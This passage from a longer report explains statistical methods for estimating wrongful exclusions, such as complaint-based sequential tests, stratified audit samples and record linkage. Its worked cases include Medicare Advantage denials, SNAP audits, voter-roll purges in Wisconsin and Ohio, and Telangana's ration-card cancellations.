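Complaints can also show where wrongful exclusions are concentrated, if someone analyses them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Academic researchers have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from looking at them as a whole. They contrast this with VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, where officials look for conditions that people report unusually often.

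Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test for this purpose in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. If women under 25 make up 10% of a lender's applicants, the analyst might ask whether they send more than 15% of the complaints, which is 1.5 times their expected share. This multiple is called β.

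The analyst repeats this comparison for every group after every new report. An ordinary significance test repeated this often would eventually give a false alarm, so Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which stay valid however often the analyst checks. One of them works like a series of bets. Each group starts with a stake of 1. In a simplified version of the example, a report from a woman under 25 multiplies her group's stake by 1.85, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If women under 25 send 15% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85, which is exactly 1, so the stake doesn't tend to grow. If they send 40%, the stake typically grows by about 16% per report.

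The test flags a group when its stake passes the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of any false alarm. With 29 groups and a 10% chance, the threshold is 290, and a group that sends 40% of reports would reach it after roughly 38 reports. (The published version adjusts the size of the bets as it goes.)

The test shows only that a group complains more than its size would suggest. To conclude that the group suffers more harm, the analyst has to assume something about how people report it. Let b be the largest factor by which the group's ratio of reports to actual harm could exceed the average ratio. If the test flags the group at β, its rate of harm is at least β / b times the average. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the group's rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average. If b could be as high as 1.75, the test can't establish that the group suffers more harm than average.

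Dai and colleagues give a second result, a lower bound on the share of the group that suffered harm. It requires assuming how often harmed and unharmed members of the group report, each as a multiple of the overall reporting rate. If β is 1.5, harmed members report at twice the overall rate and unharmed members report at exactly that rate, then at least (1.5 − 1) / (2 − 1), or half, of the group suffered harm. This would be the most useful number in the paper for measuring wrongful exclusion, but neither assumption can be checked from the reports.

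The first trial used real reports to VAERS of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The vaccines are now known to have raised this risk in young men. With β at 2 and 29 groups defined by age and sex, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Dai and colleagues conclude that the test might have identified the problem with less data than researchers used, though they ran it afterwards, knowing which condition to look for.

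The second trial is closer to wrongful exclusion. It used 2019 records from three large US mortgage lenders and counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. The refusals were real, but nobody had collected complaints, so Dai and colleagues simulated complaints in three ways. In the first, refused applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain. In the second, everyone complained. In the third, those with the worst finances, and so the weakest cases, complained most.

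With β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 638 complaints in the first simulation and 403 in the third. The groups it flagged first had on average 1.70 and 1.65 times the overall rate of harm, respectively, so it found groups with a real problem even when most complaints came from people with weak cases. Raising β to 1.8 increased the number of complaints needed in the first simulation to about 16,400, and in one of 100 runs the test had found nothing after 40,000.

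A faster test, whose guarantee holds only approximately, did worse. With β at 1.6 in the third simulation, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the overall rate of harm. That was still above the guaranteed minimum of 0.59 times the average harm (1.6 / 2.7), which was low because one group's ratio of complaints to harm was 2.7 times the average.

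The test can miss a harmed group if its members are less likely to complain. If they suffer twice the average harm but are half as likely to report it, they send exactly their expected share of complaints, and no amount of data will produce an alarm. The New York figures suggest this is a real danger, since people in poorer areas were slower to report even a dangerous tree. An operator can reasonably use an alarm to decide which exclusions to investigate first, but should not take the absence of one as a sign that a group is being treated correctly.

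## Reviewing a random sample of exclusions

An organisation can learn about people who never complain by picking exclusions at random and checking each one. A few hundred reviews can replace a range as wide as the 9% to 98% from Medicare Advantage appeals with an estimate accurate to within several percentage points. This method suits benefits, insurance and identity checks, where a reviewer can still find out whether the exclusion was right.

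### Drawing and reviewing the sample

The auditor first lists every exclusion in a chosen period, using the system's own log of decisions. The same person can appear on the list several times. Under eCFR's *Performance Reporting System*, the federal regulations for auditing the US food-benefit programme SNAP, states list each denial, suspension or termination separately. The review therefore estimates the share of exclusion decisions that were wrong, which may differ from the share of excluded people who were wrongly excluded.

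The auditor then divides the list into groups, called strata, such as regions or reasons for exclusion, and draws cases at random within each one. This guarantees enough cases from small but important groups, which a random draw from the whole list might almost miss. Every case drawn has to stay in the sample, even if the file is hard to find. The SNAP regulations forbid substitutions because swapping difficult cases for easy ones would make the sample less typical of the list.

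Reviewers judge each case against a reference standard that the auditor wrote in advance. They should see the evidence but not the original decision, the system's score or the stated reason, since a reviewer who knows the decision may defer to it or look for faults. If every file is an exclusion, reviewers know the decision anyway, so the auditor should mix in some admitted cases.

The results then need weights. If a stratum contains N exclusions and reviewers check n of them, each checked case has a weight of N / n. Adding up the weights of the wrongful cases gives the estimated number of wrongful exclusions. The wrongful share is

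wrongful share = (N₁ × p₁ + N₂ × p₂ + …) / (N₁ + N₂ + …)

where p is the proportion of checked cases in each stratum that were wrongful. Suppose software made 9,000 exclusions and staff made 1,000. Reviewers check 100 of each and find 10 software errors and 40 staff errors. The raw proportion is 50 out of 200, or 25%. But each software case stands for 90 exclusions and each staff case for only 10, so the estimate is 900 + 400 = 1,300 wrongful exclusions, or 13%.

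### How many cases to review

The last step is to report an interval. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when p is 50%, so 1,000 cases give at most about ±3 percentage points. Turning the formula round gives the sample needed for a chosen margin m:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For a margin of error of exactly three percentage points, an auditor needs to review 1,067 cases at worst, or 483 if they expect around 13% of the exclusions to be wrongful. A margin of one point requires 9,604 at worst. The total number of exclusions hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 1,000 reviews are about as precise for 10 million exclusions as for 100,000. However, three percentage points is 300,000 exclusions out of 10 million, compared with 3,000 out of 100,000.

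The margin of error for any subgroup depends on how many of the sampled cases come from it. If only 100 of the 1,000 cases come from one region, the margin for that region can be nearly ten percentage points.

When reviewers find no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. The "rule of three" covers this case. If the true wrongful share is p, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 / n. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only a wrongful share above 1%. If the company excludes a million people a year, there could still be up to 10,000 wrongful exclusions a year.

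### A sample of insurance refusals

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) applied this method to health insurance. The office, which audits the US health department, obtained a list of every prior authorization request that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused between 1 and 7 June 2019. It sampled 250 of these refusals from three strata.

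| Insurers | Refusals on the list | Refusals sampled | Weight of each sampled case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the most refusals | 5,177 | 50 | 104 |
| Four in the middle | 4,761 | 80 | 60 |
| Nine with the fewest | 2,514 | 120 | 21 |

The office took relatively few cases from the insurers with the most refusals, to avoid burdening them with file requests. This made the estimate less precise, because two insurers with over 40% of the refusals supplied only a fifth of the sample.

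Three of the 250 cases turned out to be outside the scope of the study. The other 247 represented an estimated 12,273 refusals. An estimated 13.3% of those met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have approved them. The 95% interval ran from 8.9% to 19.3%, about as wide as a simple random sample of 165 cases would have given. The estimate amounts to 1,631 wrongful refusals in one week, with a range of roughly 1,090 to 2,370.

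Multiplying the weekly estimate by 52 gives the office's illustrative annual figure of 84,812. Multiplying the interval by 52 gives about 57,000 to 123,000, but the real uncertainty is larger because the interval accounts for chance in which of that week's refusals the office drew, but not for the possibility that the first week of June was unusual. SNAP auditors avoid this weakness by drawing about a twelfth of their sample each month.

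This result also gives a rough false positive rate. Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 5% of prior authorization requests in 2018. If they refused a similar share in 2019 and every approval was correct, they wrongly refused about 0.7% of the requests they should have approved.

Insurers had reversed some of the wrongful refusals by the time the office asked for the files, three months later. These reversals made up 2.8% of all refusals, with an interval of 1.4% to 5.7%, or 343 of the 1,631 wrongful refusals, about a fifth. The other four-fifths, nearly 1,300 refusals from a single week, still stood. Most of the reversals followed an appeal, and insurers reversed every wrongful refusal in the sample that someone had appealed.

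Given the 7.5% appeal rate KFF reported for 2019, appeals alone would have shown only that the wrongful share was between about 6% and 99%. The random sample narrowed that range to ten percentage points, and its central estimate was about a sixth of the overturn rate on appeal.

KFF's figures imply that insurers reversed at least 6% of refusals on appeal, more than double the 2.8% in the sample. Some of the gap may come from late appeals, partial reversals and the insurers outside the study. Another likely reason is that some successful appeals included new documents, whereas the office counted a reversal only if the refusal had been wrong on the records in the case file.

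The 13.3% also depends on the standard used to judge refusals. Insurers may add their own clinical criteria if they are no more restrictive than Medicare's. One insurer refused a chest CT scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first. The office's physicians judged the scan necessary, and Medicare has no general rule requiring an X-ray first. Guidance from CMS, which runs Medicare, was too vague for the office to tell whether some refusals based on insurers' own criteria were allowed. The estimate therefore measures how often insurers refused care that traditional Medicare would have covered, and some of those refusals may have been within the rules.

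Reviewers knew that the insurer had refused each request and why, because they checked the request against the rules the insurer had cited. A refusal stood if one physician judged the treatment unnecessary, but if the physician judged it necessary, a panel of three had to agree before the office counted an error. This procedure guards against false accusations, but it probably misses some wrongful refusals, so the true share may be higher than 13.3%.

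The office also sampled 250 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. Of these, 67 did not belong in the study. Some were duplicates, and others recorded services that the insurer had already paid for under another arrangement. For the insurer with the most payment refusals, removing such entries reduced the estimated number of refusals from 150,405 to 66,608. Among the genuine payment refusals, 18.1% were wrongful. Dividing the errors by the number of entries on the original list would have given a much lower share.

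Individual cases can also expose faults that affect many people. While preparing a file for the office, one insurer discovered that its software had matched a physical therapist's claim to the wrong tax number, and reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. The office left out of its reversal figures any refusal that an insurer corrected after receiving the request for files, so that the audit would not change its own results.

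CMS also checks samples of refusals in its annual audits of insurers, but does not calculate a rate. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that CMS consider concentrating these audits on services with a history of wrongful refusals. This would find more errors per case reviewed, but the proportion of errors would apply only to those services. The office now lists all three of its recommendations to CMS as implemented, the last in July 2025. Finding out whether the wrongful share has fallen would require another random sample.

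A later report from the HHS Office of Inspector General, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Its summary describes no new review of case files. The 19 insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those. If the insurers decided these appeals correctly, between 17% and 99% of all refusals were wrongful, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were.

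A small sample could narrow that range considerably, and reviewers would only need to draw it from the 82% of refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose they checked 300 of these and found that 20% were wrongful. The overall wrongful share would be 17.1% + 0.82 × 20%, or about 34%, with a margin of roughly four points.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers are always right. Let sensitivity be the proportion of wrongful exclusions that reviewers recognise as wrongful, and specificity the proportion of correct exclusions that they confirm. If W is the true wrongful share, the share that reviewers report, q, is

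q = sensitivity × W + (1 − specificity) × (1 − W)

The first part is the wrongful exclusions they catch, and the second is the correct exclusions they misjudge. Solving for W gives

W = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 judge 13% of exclusions wrongful. The corrected share is (0.13 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.75, or 10.7%. Out of 1,000 exclusions, about 107 were wrongful. Reviewers identified about 85 of these and misjudged about 45 of the 893 correct exclusions as wrongful, so about a third of the 130 exclusions they judged wrongful were correct.

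The correction can be large, and it can go in either direction. The table shows the true wrongful share when reviewers report 13%.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.60 | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 21.7% | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| 0.95 | 14.5% | 10.7% | 8.4% |
| 0.90 | 6.0% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

When most exclusions are correct, a small loss of specificity can greatly inflate the estimated rate of wrongful exclusion, because reviewers have so many correct exclusions to misjudge. At a specificity of 0.87, they would label 13% of exclusions wrongful even if none were.

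These values are illustrative, not measurements of the inspector general's reviewers. An auditor can estimate the real values by mixing in test cases with known answers, or by having a more thorough panel recheck a random sample of the reviews. The sample has to include exclusions that the first reviewers confirmed, because rechecking only the errors they reported can't show how many they missed. Comparing the answers of two similar reviewers is less useful because they may share a misunderstanding.

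A handful of test cases is not enough to measure reviewers' accuracy. If reviewers confirm 95 of 100 exclusions known to be correct, their specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98. With sensitivity at 0.80, if they judge 13% of sampled exclusions wrongful, the true share could then be anywhere from 3% to 14%. Correcting for reviewer error also widens the ordinary sampling interval. With sensitivity at 0.80 and specificity at 0.95, a reported interval of 8.9% to 19.3% becomes 5.2% to 19.1%, before accounting for uncertainty about the reviewers' accuracy.

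### How SNAP audits its denials

Unusually, SNAP requires every state to audit a random sample of exclusions every year. A state that makes 5,000 or more denials, suspensions and terminations a month has to select at least 680 or 800 of them a year, depending on its sampling plan. The smallest programmes have to select at least 150. If these are treated as simple random samples, the margin of error is at most 3.8 percentage points for 680 cases and 8 points for 150. Federal staff then recheck between 75 and 160 of each state's reviews.

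The reviewers must not know the household, and must not have taken part in the decision or discussed it with those who did. They see the decision because their main task is to verify the state's reason for it. If they cannot verify that reason, the decision counts as invalid, even if the household was ineligible for another reason. But a denial for a missed interview can count as valid even though the household qualified for benefits.

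The headline result is the case and procedural error rate, which combines wrong decisions with faulty notices and procedures. In the 2023 figures from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, this rate was 44.5%. The decision was wrong in 17% of actions, and the evidence was insufficient to judge it in another 2%, so at least 25 of the 44.5 percentage points came from notices, procedures and timing alone. For example, 18% of notices were inaccurate, and the state acted late in 13% of cases.

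A state could greatly reduce its rate by rewriting its letters without correcting any wrongful denials, and the rate could fall even while wrongful denials rose. The national rate rose from 23% in fiscal year 2016 to 44.5% in 2023, but we can't tell from the totals which faults became more common. State comparisons have the same problem because the USDA Food and Nutrition Service table for fiscal year 2024 gives one combined rate per state. South Dakota's was lowest at 7.07%, followed by Wisconsin's and Idaho's at just over 18%. Reviewers already record the share of wrong decisions, and publishing it separately for each state would be far more informative.

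### What reviewers cannot see

Some files are missing or incomplete. The inspector general's reviewers depended on the records that insurers sent and could not check whether others existed. An auditor can still show how much missing files might affect the result. Suppose reviewers can judge 900 of 1,000 sampled exclusions and find 117 of them wrongful, or 13%. If the other 100 were all correct, the wrongful share of the whole sample would be 11.7%. If they were all wrongful, it would be 21.7%. The auditor should report this range, not just the 13%, because a disorganised office may be more likely both to lose files and to make mistakes.

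How thorough the review is also matters. When SNAP auditors check a household that receives benefits, they normally interview someone in person and verify the facts with sources such as employers and banks. For a denial, they mainly read the case file and may contact the household if the file doesn't settle the question. SNAP therefore investigates possible overpayments more thoroughly than possible wrongful denials.

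Reviewers can also repeat the system's mistake if they rely on the same data. A reviewer with only HMRC's travel data, which missed return journeys over the Irish land border, would have confirmed every decision to stop Child Benefit caused by this gap. The reviewer's sensitivity to those errors would have been zero, however well they did on ordinary test cases. They would have needed independent evidence, such as payroll records or bank statements, to catch the errors.

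States check some SNAP applicants' immigration status against a federal database. If the database is wrong and a state denies benefits as a result, federal regulations don't allow the reviewer to count an error, provided the state used the database properly. This rule is fair for judging the state's staff, but it means that a measure of wrongful exclusion based on these reviews leaves out people who were denied benefits because of a faulty record.

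An audit also misses any exclusion that is not on the list it samples from. SNAP auditors leave out applicants who withdrew before a decision, households whose benefits ended because their certification period expired, and households under active investigation for deliberate fraud. Some of these people may have qualified but given up on the paperwork. When a state uses software to detect fraud, a false alarm that starts an investigation can also remove the household from the audit.

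An auditor can look for such gaps by accounting for every application. If 100,000 people apply, and the state approves 80,000 and lists 12,000 denials, the other 8,000 applications ended in some other way or are still open. The auditor can sample those 8,000 as an additional stratum. This won't find people who gave up before applying.

### When wrongful denials cost the state nothing

States will soon face charges that depend on SNAP's other audit, the payment error rate, which leaves out denials. The rate is based on the dollar value of errors, so larger errors count for more, according to APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026). The federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits for more than 50 years, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026). From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more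 will have to pay part of that cost.

According to Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, a state with an error rate of at least 6% pays 5% of its benefit costs. The share rises to 10% at an error rate of 8% and to 15% at an error rate of 10%. States with the highest rates get a temporary delay. Based on the fiscal year 2025 figures, 35 states would owe a total of about $9 billion in the first year. States face no comparable penalty for wrongly denying benefits.

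Suppose a state pays 100 households $300 a month each, or $30,000 in total. Ten of them have irregular earnings and should have received only $60 each, so the state overpays them by $2,400 and its error rate is 8%. If it corrects the ten payments, the error rate falls to zero. The rate also falls to zero if the state closes the ten cases because a document is missing, but then ten eligible households lose their benefits. Either way, the state's contribution drops from 10% of benefit costs to nothing. Closing the cases is probably less work, which gives the state an incentive to do that instead of correcting the payments.

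It is hard to tell how often states do this. Bergh and Rosenbaum, who want Congress to delay and eventually repeal the new charges, write that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making SNAP harder for eligible families to get. They also report that participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million since the law passed in July 2025. But the law cut SNAP in other ways too, and we can't tell from the drop how many of those people were still eligible. New Jersey lowered its payment error rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in one year. To know whether eligible families were harmed in the process, we would have to see whether wrongful denials rose over the same period.

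Boccia and Turman (2026) argue in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* that Congress should reject a delay in the charges to states, since it would let states with high error rates keep charging federal taxpayers for improper benefits. Overpayments are costly, at 9.28% of benefit spending in fiscal year 2025. But whether the charges begin in 2027 or later, a state will save money by preventing overpayments and lose none by wrongly denying benefits, unless Congress also penalizes states based on their share of wrong denials.

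States are now buying AI tools to lower their payment error rates. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes a Michigan system that checks cases for possible errors before staff approve them. In three months it carried out 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. Michigan has not disclosed how often the system wrongly flags a case. Nevada uses software that gives each case a risk score, and the supplier reports that the software helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments. Officials in both states say staff still make the decisions. Advocates quoted in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) see little evidence of safeguards around such tools.

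Nevada has also said that its software has not led to any wrongful denials or delays. An audit sample could test the claim about denials, but the existing SNAP audit is poorly suited to this. If flagged cases made up 5% of a state's denials, a yearly sample of 680 would contain about 34 of them, and the margin of error for the share that were wrongful could be as large as 17 percentage points. The state would do better to record every flag and review a separate random sample of several hundred flagged denials. Even if reviewers found no errors in 300, a wrongful share of up to 1% would remain possible.

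Michigan has reason to check because an earlier state system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. Blake reports that the state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93% did not involve fraud. At that error rate, a random sample of 50 findings would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

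## Tracing excluded people through surveys and other records

To catch mistakes already in the case file, an investigator can take the list of excluded people and look elsewhere for evidence that they were entitled. One method, record linkage, is to match the names to records that the excluding system did not use. Another is a follow-up survey, in which interviewers telephone, write to or visit the excluded people.

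Both methods require the organisation to keep each person's full name, date of birth, address, account number and contact details that still work after the exclusion. It must also keep the date of the exclusion, the reason given and the record that triggered the decision. In the Indian state of Telangana, officials refused subsidised food to Bismillah Bee, a widow, because a computer system listed her late husband as a car owner. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), a charity helped her find the car's registration number and identify its real owner. An auditor could repeat this check for thousands of families if the state had stored the registration number with each refusal. Because these files hold personal data, the organisation should restrict access to them and set a date for deleting them.

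### Voters who had not moved

American election officials have to remove voters who have moved away, but voters often don't tell them when they move. In October 2017, ERIC, a non-profit that compares states' voter rolls with driving-licence, postal and other records, told Wisconsin that 341,855 voters might have moved. The state sent each of them a postcard. Only 6,153 replied to confirm their address, and the state removed the other 335,702 from the roll.

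Some of the removed voters then turned up for an election in February 2018. The state reactivated 12,133 registrations because of doubts about the data, and put most of the rest in separate poll books for the elections in April, August and November. Anyone listed in these books who still lived at the registered address could sign and vote.

ERIC forbids states to disclose whom it has flagged, but Wisconsin law lets the public see poll books. For *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (2021), Huber, Meredith and colleagues requested poll books from the 20 largest municipalities and a random sample of the others. They looked up each person's registration number in the state's voter files from before and after the elections. Of the 60,145 people in their sample, 1,695 had voted at the address they had supposedly left. After weighting, this represents 9,015 of 259,650 people statewide,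 or 3.5%. An estimated 730 more had voted from the same address under a new registration number, bringing the share to about 4%.

This 4% is a floor because only people who voted could reveal the mistake. Someone who still lived at the address but did not vote looks the same in the data as someone who had left the state. The true share depends on turnout among the wrongly flagged:

wrongful share = share who voted at the flagged address / turnout among the wrongly flagged

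If half of the wrongly flagged people voted, 4% implies a wrongful share of 8%. If 30% voted, it implies about 13%.

Nobody knows the real turnout of wrongly flagged people. Huber and colleagues also found that about 9% of the people in the poll books who voted somewhere in Wisconsin did so at the flagged address. Applying that 9% to everyone in the books assumes that wrongly flagged people voted at the same rate as the rest, about 41%. Huber and colleagues think 9% is probably too high, because votes by people who really had moved are harder to trace. But it could be too low if being flagged discouraged people from voting.

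The 4% also leaves out the 12,133 registrations that the state had already reactivated. If those voters had not moved either, at least 6.5% of the 335,702 removals were wrong, give or take about 1.5 percentage points for sampling error. For every voter who returned the postcard to confirm their address, three or four others had not moved but did not return it, so a lack of response is poor evidence that an exclusion was right.

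Mistakes were more common among minority registrants. About 6.5% of those in the poll books voted at the flagged address, compared with 2.7% of white registrants. Huber and colleagues estimated race from surnames and neighbourhoods because Wisconsin's voter file does not include it. Differences in turnout alone could produce such a gap, because more mistakes come to light in a group that votes more. Huber and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among people who had voted under their original registration number. More than 21% of Black voters and 17% of Hispanic voters had done so at the flagged address, against about 10% of white voters, so turnout does not explain the gap.

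Differences in turnout could hide part of the racial gap in wrongful flags. If 50% of wrongly flagged white registrants voted but only 40% of wrongly flagged minority registrants did, the true shares wrongly flagged would be about 5% for white registrants and 16% for minority registrants. Huber and colleagues suspect that minority registrants move more often, which makes it harder to tell which of their recorded addresses is current.

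### Removals in other states

Most states first mark a suspected mover as inactive. Inactive voters can still vote, but the state may delete their registrations if they neither vote nor make contact over two federal election cycles. In a draft conference paper, *The Inaccuracy of the Supplemental Process in Identifying Movers*, Swift and Loving (2026) followed more than 35.5 million registrations that 18 states had marked inactive. They counted the marking as a mistake if the registration later became active again at the same address.

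Some states require officials to treat a failure to vote as a possible sign that the voter has moved. In the 2021–22 election cycle, the average county in those states had marked about 17% of its inactive voters by mistake, compared with 10% in other states. After Iowa introduced such a rule in 2021, the share marked by mistake rose from about 5% to nearly 45% among inactive voters who had missed the previous election. When Swift and Loving adjusted for other differences between counties and states, the overall effect of these rules narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was clear only in states that did not also belong to ERIC.

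These percentages leave out wrongful removals, because a voter who becomes active again has avoided removal. In the states that did not use non-voting, 55% of inactive registrations ended in removal, and Swift and Loving treat these removals as probably correct. Any voter those states wrongly removed is in that group. If everyone who was removed or stayed inactive had still lived at the same address, the share of mistakes would be 70%, not 10%. Some of them had certainly died or confirmed a move, so 70% is too high, but the data do not show by how much.

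Sweeney and Visnaw, in *Measuring Mistakes*, studied removals from Ohio's voter roll. In June 2024, the state published a list of 158,857 registrations that it planned to delete. Three days before the November election, 1,761 of these voters, or 1.1%, were on the roll with exactly the same name and address. Allowing for small differences, such as a missing flat number, raised the count to 2,395, or 1.5%.

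This figure is not comparable with the 4% in Wisconsin, although Sweeney and Visnaw suggest that it is an improvement. A Wisconsin voter only had to turn up and sign the book, whereas an Ohio voter had to discover the problem and correct it before election day. If one in ten wrongly listed Ohioans did so, 1.5% would mean that 15% of listed voters were wrongly listed. Comparisons within Ohio have the same problem. In Trumbull County, 6.3% of listed voters returned to the roll, which could mean that the county made more mistakes or that more of its voters noticed them.

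Publishing the list in advance also lets outsiders check it before anyone loses a registration. In 2019, a data analyst found errors in a list of 235,000 Ohio voters due for removal. Officials then acknowledged that about 20% of the names should not have been there.

### Errors in matching

The matching rule can change the result. In Ohio, slightly relaxing the rule increased the number of mistakes found by 36%. A strict rule misses people whose names or addresses differ between records, while a loose one may join the records of two different people. In 620 cases on the Ohio list, even an exact match on name and address led to two different registrations, often because relatives shared a name and the roll omitted "Jr." or "Sr."

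Suppose an organisation excludes 10,000 people, and outside records prove that 500 of them were entitled. The investigator's matching finds 80% of the 500, but also wrongly links 1% of the other 9,500 to a record proving entitlement. The count is 400 + 95 = 495, which is close to the true 500, but nearly a fifth of the people counted are false matches. If the false match rate rises to 3%, the count becomes 685. The investigator should check a random sample of both matches and non-matches by hand, and publish the results under both a strict and a loose matching rule.

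The outside record may also be wrong or out of date. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that county officials in Texas obtained proof of citizenship from some voters whom SAVE, a federal database, had identified as possible noncitizens. The state had checked more than 18 million voters against SAVE and sent counties 2,724 names to investigate. Counties cancelled the registrations of people who did not answer a letter within 30 days. According to the newspaper, the state did not ask for a check against driving-licence files until May 2026, although those files hold copies of the documents people had used to prove citizenship or lawful residence.

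*Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026) reports that by September the state had confirmed that nearly 600 flagged voters were citizens. If they were all among the 2,724, at least a fifth of the people on that list were wrongly flagged, and the rest may include more citizens. Proof of citizenship in a licence file is strong evidence of a mistake, but a residence permit in the file does not show that the person is still a noncitizen. The Texas secretary of state has acknowledged that some licence records misstate people's current citizenship.

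### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

In Telangana, record linkage helped cause the exclusions. The state's Samagra Vedika system combines up to 30 government databases to decide whether families qualify for benefits. A family with a car, for example, cannot have a food ration card. Amnesty International explains that such software compares pairs of records by details such as name and address, and scores how likely they are to belong to the same person. If the score passes a threshold, it treats them as a match. A lower threshold finds more car owners whose names are spelt differently in different databases, but it also assigns more cars to people who do not own one. The system matched Bismillah Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

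Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of these cancellations, because the state began using it for food rations only in 2016, as a pilot. In April 2022, the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to carry out field checks on all cards cancelled under a 2016 central government directive (*S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, 2022). The Pulitzer Center reports that 491,899 applications for rechecking followed. By July 2022, the date of the latest public figures, the state had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471.

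| Denominator | Number | Approved applications as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 205,734 | 7.5% |
| Applications received | 491,899 | 3.1% |
| Cards cancelled | 1.86 million | 0.8% |

The Pulitzer Center concludes that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected. That minimum holds for the processed applications if the approvals were correct, but it may not hold for all cancelled cards, because families with a good case may have been more likely to apply. Among all cancelled cards, at least 0.8% were wrongly rejected, and the share would be about 90% if every card that the state had not rechecked was valid.

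Approvals are also an imperfect test of whether the original cancellation was wrong. A family may have qualified in 2022 but not several years earlier, or the reverse. Officials may also have turned away eligible families a second time. When Bismillah Bee proved that the car was not her husband's, officials accepted the evidence but refused her because of her income, which the Pulitzer Center says was within the limit.

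The state has defended Samagra Vedika by saying that the system assigned a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that the state had corrected most of these errors. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, later claimed that the system was up to 95% efficient at filtering out spurious applications. He also said that journalists had found only one wrongly excluded applicant, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). But the journalists had visited three families and confirmed that the system had wrongly tagged all of them.

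Neither percentage is a wrongful share. The 95% appears to be a catch rate, which would be 100% for a system that cancelled every card. The meaning of the 5% depends on what the state counted as a case. If it counted cancelled cards, 5% would still be 93,000 households. If it counted every household the system checked, wrong matches could make up a much larger share of the cancellations.

Amnesty International spent a year trying to test the supplier's general matching software with invented records, but access cost too much. Measuring the error rate does not require the software. The court had ordered checks on every cancelled card, yet the public figures cover only families that applied. Visits to about 1,000 households drawn at random from the full list of cancelled cards would have given a better estimate of the error rate than the 205,734 applications.

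Telangana might now be able to run a cheaper check using its new ration cards. It began distributing more than 560,000 of them in July 2025, according to South First's *No bribes, no brokers* (2025). The state could look for the recipients in its list of cancellations and investigate whether those families had also qualified when their old cards were cancelled. But in early 2024 it was still using Samagra Vedika to assess new applications. A family that the system had once wrongly recorded as owning a car could have been refused again, so the check would miss it.

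### People who cannot be found

A follow-up survey can establish facts that no database holds. According to The Reporters' Collective, thousands of people in Haryana, another Indian state, lost their pensions because algorithms used a database that wrongly listed them as dead. A visit from an interviewer would settle most of those cases. Researchers have also used field visits to examine deleted ration cards in Jharkhand. Where eligibility depends on income or residence, interviewers should ask for documents from the date of the exclusion, because people who want a benefit back have a reason to say they qualified.

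Some people will be impossible to reach, and the investigator should not count them as correct exclusions. It helps to record why each attempt failed. In Wisconsin, the post office returned 83,743 of the postcards as undeliverable, and 251,959 went unanswered. A returned postcard is some evidence that the voter had moved, whereas an unanswered one may have looked like junk mail.

Suppose interviewers telephone a random sample of 1,000 excluded people. They reach 600 and establish that 90 of them, or 15%, were entitled. The wrongly excluded share of the whole sample could be anywhere from 9% to 49%, depending on how many of the 400 they did not reach were entitled.

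Visiting all 400 may be too expensive, but the interviewers can choose 100 at random and try much harder to find them. Say they find 80, of whom 24 were entitled. Each of the 100 stands for four people, so the 24 represent 96 wrongful exclusions and the 20 still missing represent 80 unknown cases. The wrongful share now lies between 18.6% and 26.6%, before allowing for sampling error. The 15% from the telephone calls was too low because the people hardest to reach were more often entitled.

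### Customers who come back

Payment companies can use their own records to trace blocked customers. A customer whose payment is blocked may try again with another card or email address. If the second payment goes through and nobody disputes it, the first was probably honest too. *How to measure false positives in fraud systems that hide them*, a blog post by Zamir for the fraud-prevention company Sardine, recommends linking such attempts by user account, device, or a combination of name and internet address.

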